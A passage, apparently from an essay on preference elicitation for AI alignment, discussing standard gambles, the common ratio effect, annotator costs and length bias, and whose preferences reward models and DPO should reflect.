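*DPO Unchained* (2025) uses gambles to explain why people's choices between two options vary. It adopts Mark Machina's idea that people have a favourite mixture of the two. On this account, someone who picks B over A 82% of the time prefers a gamble with an 82% chance of B and an 18% chance of A to getting B for certain. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers B to A would never prefer that gamble to B. The paper mentions that users could choose between lotteries directly, which would test the idea. If people consistently chose B over the gamble, a preference for mixtures would not explain why their choices vary.

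Choosing between whole models covers every prompt at once but is slow. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeler might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. Policies with a short description are easier to judge. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) asked people online to choose between policies for prioritizing COVID-19 patients. The program selected questions to narrow down each person's utilities, then recommended the policy with the best worst case across all utilities consistent with the answers. A developer could similarly describe models by how often they write excellent, adequate and useless letters.

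### Distorted odds and failures of independence

A standard gamble can give inaccurate utilities when people give probabilities too much or too little weight. In the earlier experiments on money, people gave a chance of 2/3 too little weight but a chance of 1/3 roughly the right weight. A developer with hundreds of letters to the same landlord could therefore keep the chance of C at 1/3 and vary the letter. If a user finds a letter exactly as good as a 1/3 chance of C, with A otherwise, that letter has a utility of about 1/3. The developer can then repeat the question with that letter in place of A to find a letter with a utility of about 5/9. This method requires many letters of intermediate quality, and the weights are averages that may not fit a particular user.

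A more basic worry is that people may have no vNM utilities to measure. Suppose a user is indifferent between getting B for certain and a 60% chance of C, with A otherwise. Now divide both chances by four and give the remaining probability to A. A user with vNM utilities should also be indifferent between the resulting 25% chance of B and 15% chance of C. But many people prefer the sure option in choices like the first and the riskier one in choices like the second, which economists call the common ratio effect.

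Echenique and Tserenjigmid apply their majority-choice test to 143 published studies and find the effect in 41% of them and the opposite effect in 7%. In newer experiments with a wider range of gambles, each appeared about 10% of the time. They suggest that earlier researchers concentrated on gambles likely to produce the effect.

The standard gamble can still be useful, but these results affect which gambles a developer should choose. If a user's indifference probability depends on the rest of the gamble, the developer should ask about mixtures that resemble the policies being considered. A measurement based on a 15% chance of C would be a poor guide to a model that writes C most of the time. Asking the scaled-down question as well would show how much the answer varies.

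### The cost of asking, and whose answers to use

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare the quality of outputs, against 4.73 minutes for scoring with a detailed rubric. At 1.92 minutes each, the 50 answers needed to distinguish the user with an indifference probability of 0.6 from Ruth would take more than an hour and a half. The user should need less time because they only have to read the letters once, but they may also remember and repeat their previous answers. Gambles also can't correct errors of judgment, because an annotator who overrates long letters will accept too much risk to get one. *JudgmentBench* estimates that about two thirds of its annotators' above-chance preference for the better outputs was associated with length.

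The developer must also decide whose attitude to risk to measure. Whitfill and Slocum take the preferences in their theory to be the developer's own, although their data are the amounts five labelers would pay. An annotator who chooses between gambles over a stranger's letter doesn't suffer if the landlord ignores it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry reward learning as a possible hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule for weighing people's interests that nobody chose openly. It adds that DPO has the same problem because it contains no theory of whose preferences count. Replacing Bradley–Terry scores with measured utilities would not supply that theory.

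*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to compare ways of learning a lottery over them. Two methods that learned from the population as a whole raised overall welfare compared with serving a coffee at random, but lowered it for several of the groups studied, which were defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The paper's measure of how far the worst-off group falls short (lower is better) was 1.25 and 1.28 for these two methods, 1.12 for a random coffee, and 1.08 for a method designed to protect every group.

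Suppose half of a chatbot's users are like Ruth and half are like Ines. If A has utility 0 and C has utility 1 for everyone, B has an average utility of 0.52 and a coin toss between A and C has 0.5, so the adequate letter is slightly better on average. This calculation assumes everyone has the same amount at stake between A and C. A tenant facing eviction has far more at stake than one with a dripping tap, and standard gambles can't reveal that difference because each person's utilities have their own unit. For letters that affect only the person who asked for them, the developer could avoid averaging by letting each user say how much risk to take.
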